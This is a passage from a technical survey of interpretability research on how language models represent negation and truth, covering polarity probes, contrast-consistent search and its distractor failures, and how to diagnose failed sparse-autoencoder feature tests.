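A probe that works on negated statements doesn't show how the model handles "not", or whether it uses the direction the probe found. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, tested this in a simpler setting, where the truth of a claim follows from an assumption in the prompt. If the assumption is "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" is false and "John visited PlaceB" is undetermined.

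They propose that the model computes something like

relation = match × polarity of the assumption × polarity of the claim

Match is 1 if both sentences describe the same event and 0 otherwise. Each polarity is +1 or −1. A relation of +1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means unknown. In the example, the relation is 1 × (−1) × (+1) = −1. Negating both sentences leaves the relation unchanged, because the two sign changes cancel.

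Two of the seven models tested follow this rule closely. With one relevant assumption and two irrelevant ones in the prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B answered 98.9 percent of the questions correctly and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini 89.4 percent. Negating the relevant assumption had 37 times as much effect on Qwen's preference between "true" and "false" as negating an irrelevant one. Four of the seven models got less than 60 percent right when the events didn't match, so the task isn't trivial.

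Doan and colleagues then searched for the part of the activations that represents each polarity. They trained a set of 64 directions so that copying the activation along them from one prompt to another would change the answer as the formula predicts. Directions that carry the final answer instead of the polarity might also produce the predicted change, so the researchers included pairs of prompts that distinguish the two. For example, they took the activation from a prompt in which both sentences had been negated, which left the answer the same. Copying the answer would therefore change nothing, while copying the claim's polarity should turn "true" into "false".

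The reported results are for whichever control did worst. For the claim's polarity, Qwen3-8B gave the predicted answer in 88.1 percent of cases and Phi-4 Mini in 77.0 percent. For the assumption's polarity, the figures were 70.2 and 68.3 percent. The directions also worked for forms of negation other than "did not", and partly for a collection of more natural sentences.

This is some of the best evidence that models represent polarity in a form that affects their answers. However, 64 directions trained for the purpose are much more flexible than one truth direction, and the 70 percent result leaves many cases unexplained. The task also requires comparing a claim with a sentence in the prompt, so the results may not apply to sentences like "Paris is not in Japan", where the model has to recall the fact.

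### Typos, word order and translation

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether a model still separates true from false when a statement looks unfamiliar. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences to sound like the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), translated them into French and Spanish, and negated them. For each type of change, they trained new probes on some of the changed statements and tested them on others. A low score therefore can't be the result of training the probe only on ordinary English, but this doesn't establish what the score shows about the model.

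The study measures unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. If a model gave every token in a sentence a probability of 1 in 20, the sentence's perplexity would be 20. The study covers ten models from four families, four datasets and more than 2,000 probes.

On the statements that Azaria and Mitchell collected, probes for Llama 3.1 8B began with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order raised the statements' perplexity. It also fell for the other datasets and for most of the other models, but at very different rates. It hardly changed for Gemma 3 4B and fell most for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model. On questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in their original form, the AUROC started higher but still fell at least as steeply.

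Some of the decline may occur because enough typos in the name of a city or an element can remove the information that makes a statement true. Reordering the words is a fairer test because it keeps every word.

Translation reduced the AUROC more than perplexity would suggest, since the French and Spanish sentences were hardly less probable than the English ones. So unfamiliarity, at least as measured by perplexity, doesn't fully explain the decline. Karne also found that features respond less reliably after translation, but Karne kept existing features fixed. Haller and colleagues found that even new probes trained on the translated statements did worse. But they used machine translation, so translation errors may account for part of the decline.

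Negating the statements did not increase perplexity or the nonlinear probes' error rate. Haller and colleagues list negation among changes that preserve meaning, though they also note that it flips the truth value of every statement. The flip would be crucial for a probe trained on the original statements, but it hardly matters for their test because they trained and tested new probes entirely on negated statements with corrected labels.

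They take the result as a sign that Levinstein and Herrmann's failures came from the trained probes and not from the model's representations. But a new probe can pass this test even if the model has no general truth direction. In the two-dimensional example, suppose t_G is zero and only t_P remains. True negated statements are then at (0, −2) and false ones at (0, 2). A probe trained on them would learn the direction (0, −1) and classify every negated statement correctly. A probe trained on affirmative statements would learn (0, 1) and misclassify them all.

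## Can consistency under negation find truth without labels?

Consistency under negation can't reliably find truth without labels. A researcher can search for a direction whose scores reverse when the answer to a question changes from "yes" to "no". Sometimes the search finds a direction that separates true answers from false ones very well. But many other features can meet this requirement, and the search tends to find whichever is most prominent in the activations.

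This method is appealing because it needs no labels. The truth probes in the previous section learned from statements that people had labeled true or false. People can't provide such labels for questions that no one can answer, and if the labelers share a misconception, the probe may learn it too.

### How contrast-consistent search works

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). It has four steps:

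1. Write out each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These two texts form a contrast pair. One of them is right, but the method doesn't use that information.
2. Run both texts through the model and save the activation at the last token of each.
3. Normalize the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.
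4. Train a probe to give each pair two scores that are consistent and confident.

The third step is necessary because the texts in a pair differ both in their ending, "Yes" or "No", and in whether they are true. Suppose one entry of the activation is 3 after every "Yes" and 1 after every "No". Subtracting the average for each ending makes this entry 0 in every text, so the probe can't use it.

The probe calculates w · x + b, as before, and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Write p⁺ for its score on the "Yes" text and p⁻ for its score on the "No" text. Training minimizes the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

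consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence loss penalizes any pair in which neither score is close to 0.

To answer a question, the probe averages its two estimates of "yes":

answer = ½ (p⁺ + (1 − p⁻))

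The losses don't determine whether a high answer means "yes" or "no", so Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported the more accurate one. A CCS probe scored this way can't get below 50 percent.

### The loss for one pair

Researchers can also build contrast pairs from a statement and its negation. For "The earth is flat" (p⁺) and "The earth is not flat" (p⁻), four invented probes would have these losses:

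| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks truth | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Stuck at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ignores "not" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 0.8125 |
| Only detects "not" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The losses rule out a probe that ignores "not", which was the main failure of probes trained on affirmative statements. But a probe that only detects "not" does exactly as well on the losses as one that tracks truth, even though it rates "The earth is flat" as true, so excluding it depends entirely on the normalization step.

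The scores also aren't the model's own probabilities. If a probe changes its scores from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.01 and 0.99, its loss falls from 0.16 to 0.0001, so training rewards extreme scores however uncertain the model is. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) tested probes on UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with an encoder and a decoder. On one dataset, a probe on the decoder was 98 percent accurate with scores close to 0.5, while a probe on the encoder gave more extreme scores but was only 52 percent accurate.

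### The reported accuracies

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which covered tasks such as judging film reviews, identifying topics and answering questions about a passage. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the datasets.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take the answer the model considers more probable | 62.8% |
| The same, adjusted so that each answer comes up half the time | 67.2% |
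| CCS | 71.2% |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% |

On average, CCS was more accurate than the models' own answers but less accurate than a probe trained with labels. Its accuracy ranged from 61.7 percent for GPT-J to 82.1 percent for UnifiedQA.

Probes also worked on tasks they hadn't been trained for. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 percent accuracy across the datasets. This is better evidence than the low loss, because a probe that had learned some quirk of the product reviews would probably have failed on the other datasets.

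The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This suggests that CCS can find information that the model's answers don't reflect. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy only by making the prompt unusual.

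Fifty percent is too low a baseline for judging CCS. When Fry and colleagues tested probes on five datasets, random directions averaged 64 percent accuracy, CCS 71 percent and labeled probes 87 percent. Random directions can exceed 50 percent because the researchers choose the better of the two readings afterwards, and because many directions carry some information about the answer.

### Any yes-or-no property can reach the lowest loss

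Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent under negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the CCS loss can't support this argument.

Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now define a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its losses are

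consistency loss = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

and its answer is

½ (h + (1 − (1 − h))) = h

The probe has the lowest possible loss, but its answers depend only on the number of letters in the question. It answers "yes" to "Are cats mammals?", which has 14 letters, and "no" to "Are lions mammals?", which has 15.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Any probe can be converted into another with the same loss whose answers follow any chosen property. The new probe replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the original answer disagrees with the property. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7. The consistency loss stays at 0.01, but the answer changes from "yes" (0.75) to "no" (0.25).

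The original confidence loss would change slightly, because it rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a symmetric version:

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

This is 0.04 before and after the swap, so the total loss stays at 0.05.

The theorems show that such probes exist mathematically. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that a linear probe on a real model's activations can represent them, or that training would find them. A model may well have no direction for the number of letters in a question, for example. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether CCS finds truth in practice.

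### "Banana", "Shed" and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Each contrast pair consisted of two texts about the same review, one stating that it was positive and the other that it was negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" in the other half.

They trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points. They also tried two standard methods that don't use consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means sorts the data into groups. With the extra words, accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50 percent for all three methods. PCA and k-means mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100 percent accuracy. A probe trained with labels still worked, so the activations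 contained the right answer.

The extra word can affect CCS even though both texts in a pair end with it. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that this is because the model represents combinations of the word and the answer. Suppose the "positive" and "negative" texts differ by 5 along some direction when they end in "Banana", and by 3 when they end in "Shed". Normalization removes the average difference of 4, which leaves +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". A probe can then score "positive" high in every "Banana" pair and "negative" high in every "Shed" pair, which keeps both CCS losses low.

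Real datasets rarely contain anything like this, so the next experiment used a more natural distractor. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion, which the researchers chose at random. All three methods were better at predicting Alice's opinion than at predicting the review's actual sentiment. The effect was weaker in an instruction-tuned version of Google's T5 model, where it became clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

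This experiment doesn't show that the probes had found Alice's beliefs. The probes could instead have been detecting whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text, as Farquhar and colleagues note. In either case, they weren't tracking the right answer.

In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers about companies. The probes had to identify the topic of a new text that Alice had not yet commented on. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer for companies, as Alice would, but did well on other topics. PCA and k-means were mostly accurate on all topics. The result also depends on the model, since accuracy was high on all topics with the instruction-tuned T5, and Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect on three other models.

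### A low loss at chance accuracy

Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30B, using pairs of simple statements and their negations. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was 50 to 57 percent, little better than the minimum possible score.

| Layer | Loss | Accuracy | Average score without "not" | Average score with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |
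| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |

About half of the statements in each group were true, so a truth probe should have averaged about 0.5 in both. At layers 56 and 60, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation. The probe at layer 52 achieved a low loss in some other way.

Normalization should have prevented the probes from detecting "not", because subtracting each group's average gives the two groups the same average position along every direction, which makes it hard for a linear probe to tell them apart. But these figures come from a small neural network with 100 hidden neurons, and a nonlinear probe like this can still use other differences, such as how widely each group is spread. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar results across the methods they tried, so this may not be the whole explanation.

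CCS can work on simple statements. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained linear CCS probes on a middle layer of Llama 2 7B. The probes averaged 91 to 100 percent accuracy on statements about cities, number comparisons and Spanish words. Levinstein and Herrmann got much worse results, but it is hard to say why because the two studies used different models, layers, probes and statements.

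### "True" or "true and commonly believed"?

Levinstein and Herrmann also make a logical argument that doesn't depend on their experiment. Any proposition and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1, including propositions about more than truth. For a statement x,

Pr(x is true and commonly believed) + Pr(x is false or not commonly believed) = 1

So a probe could follow "true and commonly believed" and still satisfy the rule that motivates CCS. Consistency alone can't distinguish truth from other properties that satisfy the same rule.

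This example needs a qualification because CCS compares x with "not x". If x is true but obscure, neither x nor "not x" is both true and commonly believed. A probe that tested both for this property would score each near 0, and the consistency loss would penalize it. To avoid the penalty, the probe would have to treat statements and their negations differently.

"Believed by most people", which Levinstein and Herrmann also mention, is a stronger example. If most people believe that bats are blind, a probe for common belief would score "Bats are blind" at 0.95 and "Bats are not blind" at 0.05. It would be wrong, but its loss would be as low as a truth probe's. The two probes disagree only about common misconceptions and questions on which people have no settled view, and an easy dataset contains few of these.

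One reply, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns, is that a model probably has only a few features of this kind, so researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs would be roughly consistent under negation.

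### Which direction does training find?

The theorems leave open which of the many consistent probes training will choose. To find out, Schouten and Bloem trained probes with only one of the two losses:

| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Spanish words | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

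The consistency loss was meant to identify truth, but probes trained without it did much better than probes trained without the confidence loss. One reason is that a direction along which the activations hardly vary gives every text a score of about 0.5. The scores of a statement and its negation then add up to about 1, which satisfies the consistency loss whether or not the direction tracks truth. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot.

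This agrees with the results for other methods. In Burns and colleagues' tests, PCA on the differences between the two texts' activations in each pair was 70.1 percent accurate, compared with 71.2 percent for CCS. Fry and colleagues reached 75.6 percent with a different loss, compared with 71.1 percent for CCS, though they used labels to choose one of its settings. They conclude that the contrast pairs account for most of the success. If two texts are nearly identical except that one is true, the largest difference between their activations will often be related to truth.

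The most consistent direction in a model's activations will not track truth if something else differs more between the paired statements. Schouten and Bloem found an example in COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects to which nobody had added a distractor. One item begins "The host served dinner to his guests" and offers the continuations "His guests were gracious" and "His guests went hungry". The most consistent direction tracked which continuation was more pleasant. The second most consistent direction picked the plausible one 70 percent of the time, while CCS averaged 59 percent or less.

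Their method ranks directions by consistency, which can help show whether the pairs isolate a single feature. They probably do if one direction is far more consistent than the rest. If several stand out, as in COPA, someone still has to work out which one represents truth.

### Removing the distractors

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractors before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalization, averages the two activations in each pair, which should cancel most of the difference between the true text and the false one. It then sorts the averages into clusters and normalizes each cluster separately. In the example with differences of 5 and 3, the "Banana" pairs would form one cluster and the "Shed" pairs another. Subtracting 5 in the first cluster and 3 in the second removes the distractor's effect.

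The table gives the accuracy for Mistral 7B:

| Distractor | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Labeled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The gains are large, except for PCA with Alice's opinion. But cluster normalization didn't make the probes less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When Laurito and colleagues asked about common misconceptions, CCS was 66 percent accurate with a plain prompt and 76 percent with one that introduced a careful professor. The method changed neither figure by more than one percentage point. They also say the method can't separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

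Other natural distractors are still a problem. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and several other methods on Llama 3.1. One dataset contained political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method's answers matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. Adding cluster normalization in part of their tests didn't change their conclusions.

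The ordinary normalization step has another weakness. If every answer in the training set is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false. Subtracting each group's average then removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". CCS did much worse in this situation, as expected. But it did at least as well as usual when every answer was incorrect, which is odd because the same reasoning applies.

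### Measuring consistency instead of searching for it

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applies CCS to harmful and safe statements rather than false and true ones. Its method, Polarity-Aware CCS, measures whether a trained probe treats opposite sentences consistently. In one dataset, each pair consists of a sentence and its negation. In another, many pairs are independently worded, such as a stereotype about women and the statement "Women are effective leaders in many fields".

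Each sentence appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", which gives four scores: S⁺ and S⁻ for the safe sentence and H⁺ and H⁻ for the harmful one. The researchers combine them into two measures:

contradiction index = S⁺ · H⁺ + S⁻ · H⁻

polar consistency = ½ [(S⁺ − H⁻)² + (S⁻ − H⁺)²] × sign(S⁺ − H⁺) × sign(H⁻ − S⁻)

The contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both sentences or rejects both. Polar consistency is close to zero when the probe accepts one sentence and rejects the other, and negative when the probe's preference changes between "Yes" and "No". For scores of 0.92, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.89, the contradiction index is 0.17 and polar consistency is 0.001.

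Neither measure is enough by itself. A probe stuck at 0.5 has a polar consistency of exactly 0, and a probe that consistently prefers harmful statements does as well as one that prefers safe statements. A probe that combined "not" with the final "Yes" or "No" could also do very well on both measures. But "not" appears in about half of both the safe and the harmful sentences, so this probe would separate the two groups with only about 53 percent accuracy. The researchers therefore also measure accuracy, and their main comparison includes only layers with accuracy above 62.5 percent.

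A control experiment replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This keeps the form of the sentence but removes the negation, so a probe that depends on what "not" means should do worse. Probes did worse in models with at least 2 billion parameters, where polar consistency changed by 0.274 on average and the contradiction index by 0.322. The same two measures differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 between the negated pairs and the independently worded pairs.

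The study covers 16 models. In the larger models, 28 percent of layers separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75 percent accuracy, compared with 1.6 percent of layers in the smaller ones. Instruction-tuned models tended to be more accurate and less contradictory.

However, the median contradiction index for large models at 75 percent accuracy or better was 0.41. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would score 0.5, so even these probes were often far from consistent. The control is good evidence that the larger models' activations reflect the meaning of "not". But a probe that separates safe from harmful statements could be tracking politeness or social approval, so the results don't show that CCS finds truth.

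### A test that the search has already used

Negation is a useful test of a feature found in another way, because the feature could easily fail. CCS instead searches through all possible directions for one that passes. A low loss then mainly shows that the search succeeded. Levinstein and Herrmann's probe, for example, had a loss of 0.003 but an accuracy of 57 percent. The same problem arose with the SAEs that Erdogan and Lucic trained to keep their features the same under rotation.

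Testing the probe on new contrast pairs can show that it hasn't memorized its training examples, but not that it tracks truth. A "Banana" probe would also be consistent on new pairs that end in "Banana" or "Shed". Testing predictions that weren't used to find the probe gives better evidence. A truth probe should work on unrelated tasks, and its answer shouldn't change with Alice's opinion or the wording of the question.

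Researchers could also add some of these requirements to the training. That would probably exclude random words, but it would leave fewer requirements for testing the probe afterward. Farquhar and colleagues expect that probes could still find the beliefs of a simulated character, since those beliefs would follow much the same logic as the model's own knowledge.

The remaining check is to compare the probe's answers with known ones, which requires labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that on questions humans can't answer, where a method like CCS would be most useful, a probe could track the wrong feature without anyone noticing.

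## When a feature fails a test, what has failed?

A failed test doesn't show what went wrong. The label may be wrong or the feature unreliable. But the change to the input may also have altered its meaning, the model may not have understood the new text, or the tester may have read the feature at the wrong place.

Take feature 8424, "diseases and conditions", which missed Karne's sentence about infectious diseases only in Serbian Latin. That single miss fits five explanations, and each leads to a different verdict:

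| What may have happened | How to check | Verdict if the check confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The change altered the meaning | Have a native speaker read the Latin version | The test was invalid |
| The model didn't understand the new text | Ask it in Serbian Latin what the sentence is about | The model is at fault, not only the feature |
| The readout was too strict | Look at the feature's score below its threshold, at other tokens and in other layers | The feature responded, but the test didn't register it |
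| A related feature fired instead | Find the features that fire only on the Latin version and remove them one by one | The model represents the concept, but the SAE splits it up |
| The label is too broad | Test a narrower label on new sentences | The feature is sound and needs a new label |

A change of meaning is very unlikely here, because a professional translated the sentence and fixed rules convert one alphabet into the other. We can't tell from the miss alone which of the other four explanations is right. Someone who uses feature 8424 as an alarm may not care, since the alarm didn't go off either way, but the answer matters a lot to someone who wants to know whether the model represents diseases in Serbian.

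### Did the change alter the meaning?

Language models often write the test sentences, and they make more mistakes than one might expect. Native speakers corrected 88 of Karne's 300 Serbian paraphrases, 74 because the meaning had changed and 14 only because they sounded unnatural. Those 74 would have been unfair tests of a content label, compared with 10 of the 300 Russian paraphrases and 11 of the English ones.

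All of these sentences had already passed an automatic check, in which a multilingual model scored how similar they were in meaning, so such a check evidently can't replace readers. Most of the corrections were small, with a median of two or three words, but one word is enough to change a number or turn "some" into "most".

Readers can also disagree about the same paraphrase, as two people did for 23 of the 100 Serbian paraphrases they both judged. The errors did not matter much in this study, since Karne found no robust difference between the accepted and the corrected paraphrases.

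Someone who reads only a feature's misses and wants to excuse them will probably find reasons to. A blind comparison, like the one by Tian and colleagues, avoids this.

### Did the model understand the changed input?

If a model can't understand a misspelled or translated sentence, we can't expect its features to track the meaning. One control is to keep only the items the model gets right. Haller and colleagues did this with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They paired each question with one of its four answers and trained probes to separate right answers from wrong ones, first on all the questions and then only on those Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly.

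They measured how fast performance fell as typos and other changes made the text less familiar. A more negative slope means a faster fall.

| Method | All questions | Correctly answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear probe | −0.53 | −0.67 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | −0.59 | −0.67 |

If ignorance had caused the decline, the slopes should have been flatter for questions the model could answer, but they were slightly steeper. That difference is probably too small to interpret, since the slope for the same model, probe and benchmark is −1.76 elsewhere in the paper, perhaps because that analysis covers fewer topics. But nothing suggests that the problem goes away when the model knows the answer.

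The control is weaker than it sounds, though. With four options, some right answers are lucky guesses. If a model knows 60 answers in 100 and guesses the rest, about 10 of its 70 correct answers will be luck. More importantly, the researchers selected questions that the model answered correctly in their original wording. A model can know that hydrogen has the atomic number 1 and still be unable to read a sentence with five typos. Ruling that out would require questions that the model also answers correctly after the change.

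Keeping only the items a model answers correctly can still discard some whose activations contain the right information. It would have done so in an experiment by Haller and colleagues, where negating simple statements made the model noticeably worse at saying whether they were correct, but probes trained on the negated statements did as well as before.

### Was the readout too strict?

An SAE calculates a score for a feature even when the feature is off. In the SAEs that Karne used, the feature turns on only if this score exceeds the feature's own threshold. Suppose the threshold is 340, and the score is 520 for an English sentence and 310 for its Serbian translation. The test counts the translation as a miss. If unrelated Serbian sentences score around 50, the feature has clearly responded to the translation, and a lower threshold would catch it. If the unrelated sentences score around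 300, a lower threshold would only add false alarms. Anyone with access to the SAE can look up the real scores. Calculating an AUROC from them avoids choosing a threshold.

At one layer, Karne found that only 11.6 percent of active features were within 10 percent of their threshold. This makes it less likely that tiny fluctuations caused most of the misses. However, the figure covers only features that fired, and the scores of features that didn't fire would be better evidence. Huang and colleagues showed that in a TopK SAE the cutoff also depends on the other features, so the tester should compare scores from before the cutoff is applied.

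The token position matters as well. Karne read only the last token, and the sentence about infectious diseases goes on to mention dangerous animals, so feature 8424 might have stopped firing by then. Taking the highest activation anywhere in the sentence would detect this, but it also gives the feature more chances to fire by accident, so the tester has to apply the same rule to unrelated sentences.

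A probe can fail because it reads the wrong layer. Haller and colleagues picked the best layer for each dataset using the original statements and kept it for the changed ones. If the model needs a few more layers to make sense of a typo, the probe would do worse even though the information appears later. This is plausible because truth directions depend strongly on the layer. Testing several layers and choosing the best one for each change, using examples that aren't part of the final test, would fix this.

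### Did another feature fire instead?

A dictionary of features doesn't have to divide up concepts the way people do. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this using the first letter of a word, where the correct answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and recorded the activations at the word. They then trained a probe for each letter and looked for the SAE feature closest to each probe.

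For the letter L, one SAE had two such features. Feature 7112 fired on words starting with a lowercase "l", and feature 7657 on words starting with a capital "L". Researchers call this feature splitting. A tester who labeled feature 7112 "starts with L" would record a miss on "Louise", although the two features together cover the letter well. To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues trained probes that could use only one SAE feature, then two, and so on. If adding a feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted that feature as part of a split.

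Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE, feature 6510 looked like a good detector of words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short", and feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fired instead.

The researchers tested whether feature 1085 had taken over the information about the letter by removing features one at a time and measuring how much the model's preference for the answer "S" fell. On "short", removing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. Once they had taken out only the part of feature 1085 that pointed in the probe's "starts with S" direction, removing the rest of the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model still represented the fact that "short" starts with S, but the SAE had stored it in the feature for the word.

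The penalty on the strengths explains why. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is then s + h, and an SAE can reproduce it exactly in two ways:

two features: 1 · s + 1 · h, with strengths that add up to 2

one feature: √2 · (s + h)/√2, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41

Training favors the single feature because its penalty is lower. The "starts with S" feature then has to stay off on "short", or the letter would be counted twice.

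Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in artificial data made from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one occurred only together with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", the SAE learned a version of the general feature that turned off whenever the specific one was present. The artificial features were clean, so the training objective caused the failure.

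They also measured how often this happens in real models:

absorption rate = words for which another feature carries the letter ÷ words the probe gets right

A word counts as a case of absorption only if every feature found for the letter is off, the probe still identifies the letter, and removing one other feature has a much larger effect than removing any other. This probably undercounts absorption, since it leaves out cases where several features together represent the letter or the main feature fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to a later token. The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) tries to mitigate absorption with SAEs that explicitly learn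 hierarchies of features.

The same check would work for a miss in Serbian. Someone could train a probe to recognize disease sentences in Serbian Latin, collect the sentences that the probe gets right but feature 8424 misses, and remove the active features one by one. Karne acknowledges that a more general feature may fire when the expected one doesn't, which would be the reverse of absorption, but leaves this to future work.

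### Carrying a probe over or training a new one

When a probe fails on changed text, researchers can either report the failure, which shows that the probe doesn't generalize to that text, or train a new probe on the text to test whether the information can still be read from the model's activations.

| Original probe on the changed text | New probe on the changed text | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
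| Works | Works | The same direction tracks the concept before and after the change |
| Fails | Works | The information is there, but the original direction doesn't track it |
| Fails | Fails | The information is gone, or this kind of probe can't read it at this layer |

Levinstein and Herrmann applied their existing probes to negated statements and found that they failed, while Haller and colleagues trained new probes that worked. Both results can be right. The first matters more for building a lie detector, because nobody can train a new probe for every phrasing, while the second matters more for understanding what the model represents.

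When a probe still works on inputs changed in a way that was absent from its training data, the result is informative about how generally the model can use its knowledge, because one direction has tracked the concept through the change. Haller and colleagues argue that applying a probe to such inputs "tells us nothing" about this, which is fair only when the probe fails.

A new probe can also succeed without a general truth direction, as the invented example with Paris showed. A simple check is to test the new probe on the original statements. If a probe trained on negated statements ranks false affirmative statements above true ones, it detects something other than truth.

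Unlike Azaria and Mitchell, Haller and colleagues didn't hold out a topic for testing, so their new probes could learn from negated statements about cities before being tested on other negated statements about cities. Holding out a topic would show whether what the probes learned applies to topics they weren't trained on.

### Is the label broader than the feature?

Neuronpedia labeled feature 24625 in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions that use "n't". In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the feature on "won't" and "don't" and found zero activation both times, though it did respond to "can't". The feature misses most contractions if judged by Neuronpedia's label, but it fits the label "can't" well, apart from occasional firing elsewhere.

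This ambiguity is worse for SAE features than for neurons. A neuron is part of the model, so when its label predicts badly, the label is a bad description. An SAE feature is an approximation, as Tian and colleagues point out, so a failed prediction could come from a bad label or a badly learned feature. Their label-free test helps to separate the two. For feature 24625, the generated texts would presumably contain "can't", and the feature would fire on them. If a feature also fails to fire on texts generated this way, a new label alone won't fix the problem.

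### Finding examples that refute a label

Random test sentences rarely reveal that a label is too broad, as with the explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. The research group EleutherAI instead uses features with similar directions to test whether a label is precise enough to distinguish similar contexts.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the ones that activate a feature but don't activate it themselves. For the "can't" feature, "I won't go" would be a close negative of "I can't go". They found that such sentences refute bad explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing labeling methods.

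They also changed how the labeling model writes explanations. It produces a structured explanation made of components instead of one free-form phrase, and a tree-based search refines it over several rounds. Both changes improved the explanations. Components are useful because a counterexample can show which one is wrong. If an explanation listed "a negative contraction" and "after any auxiliary verb" separately, the feature's failure to activate on "won't" would refute only the second component.

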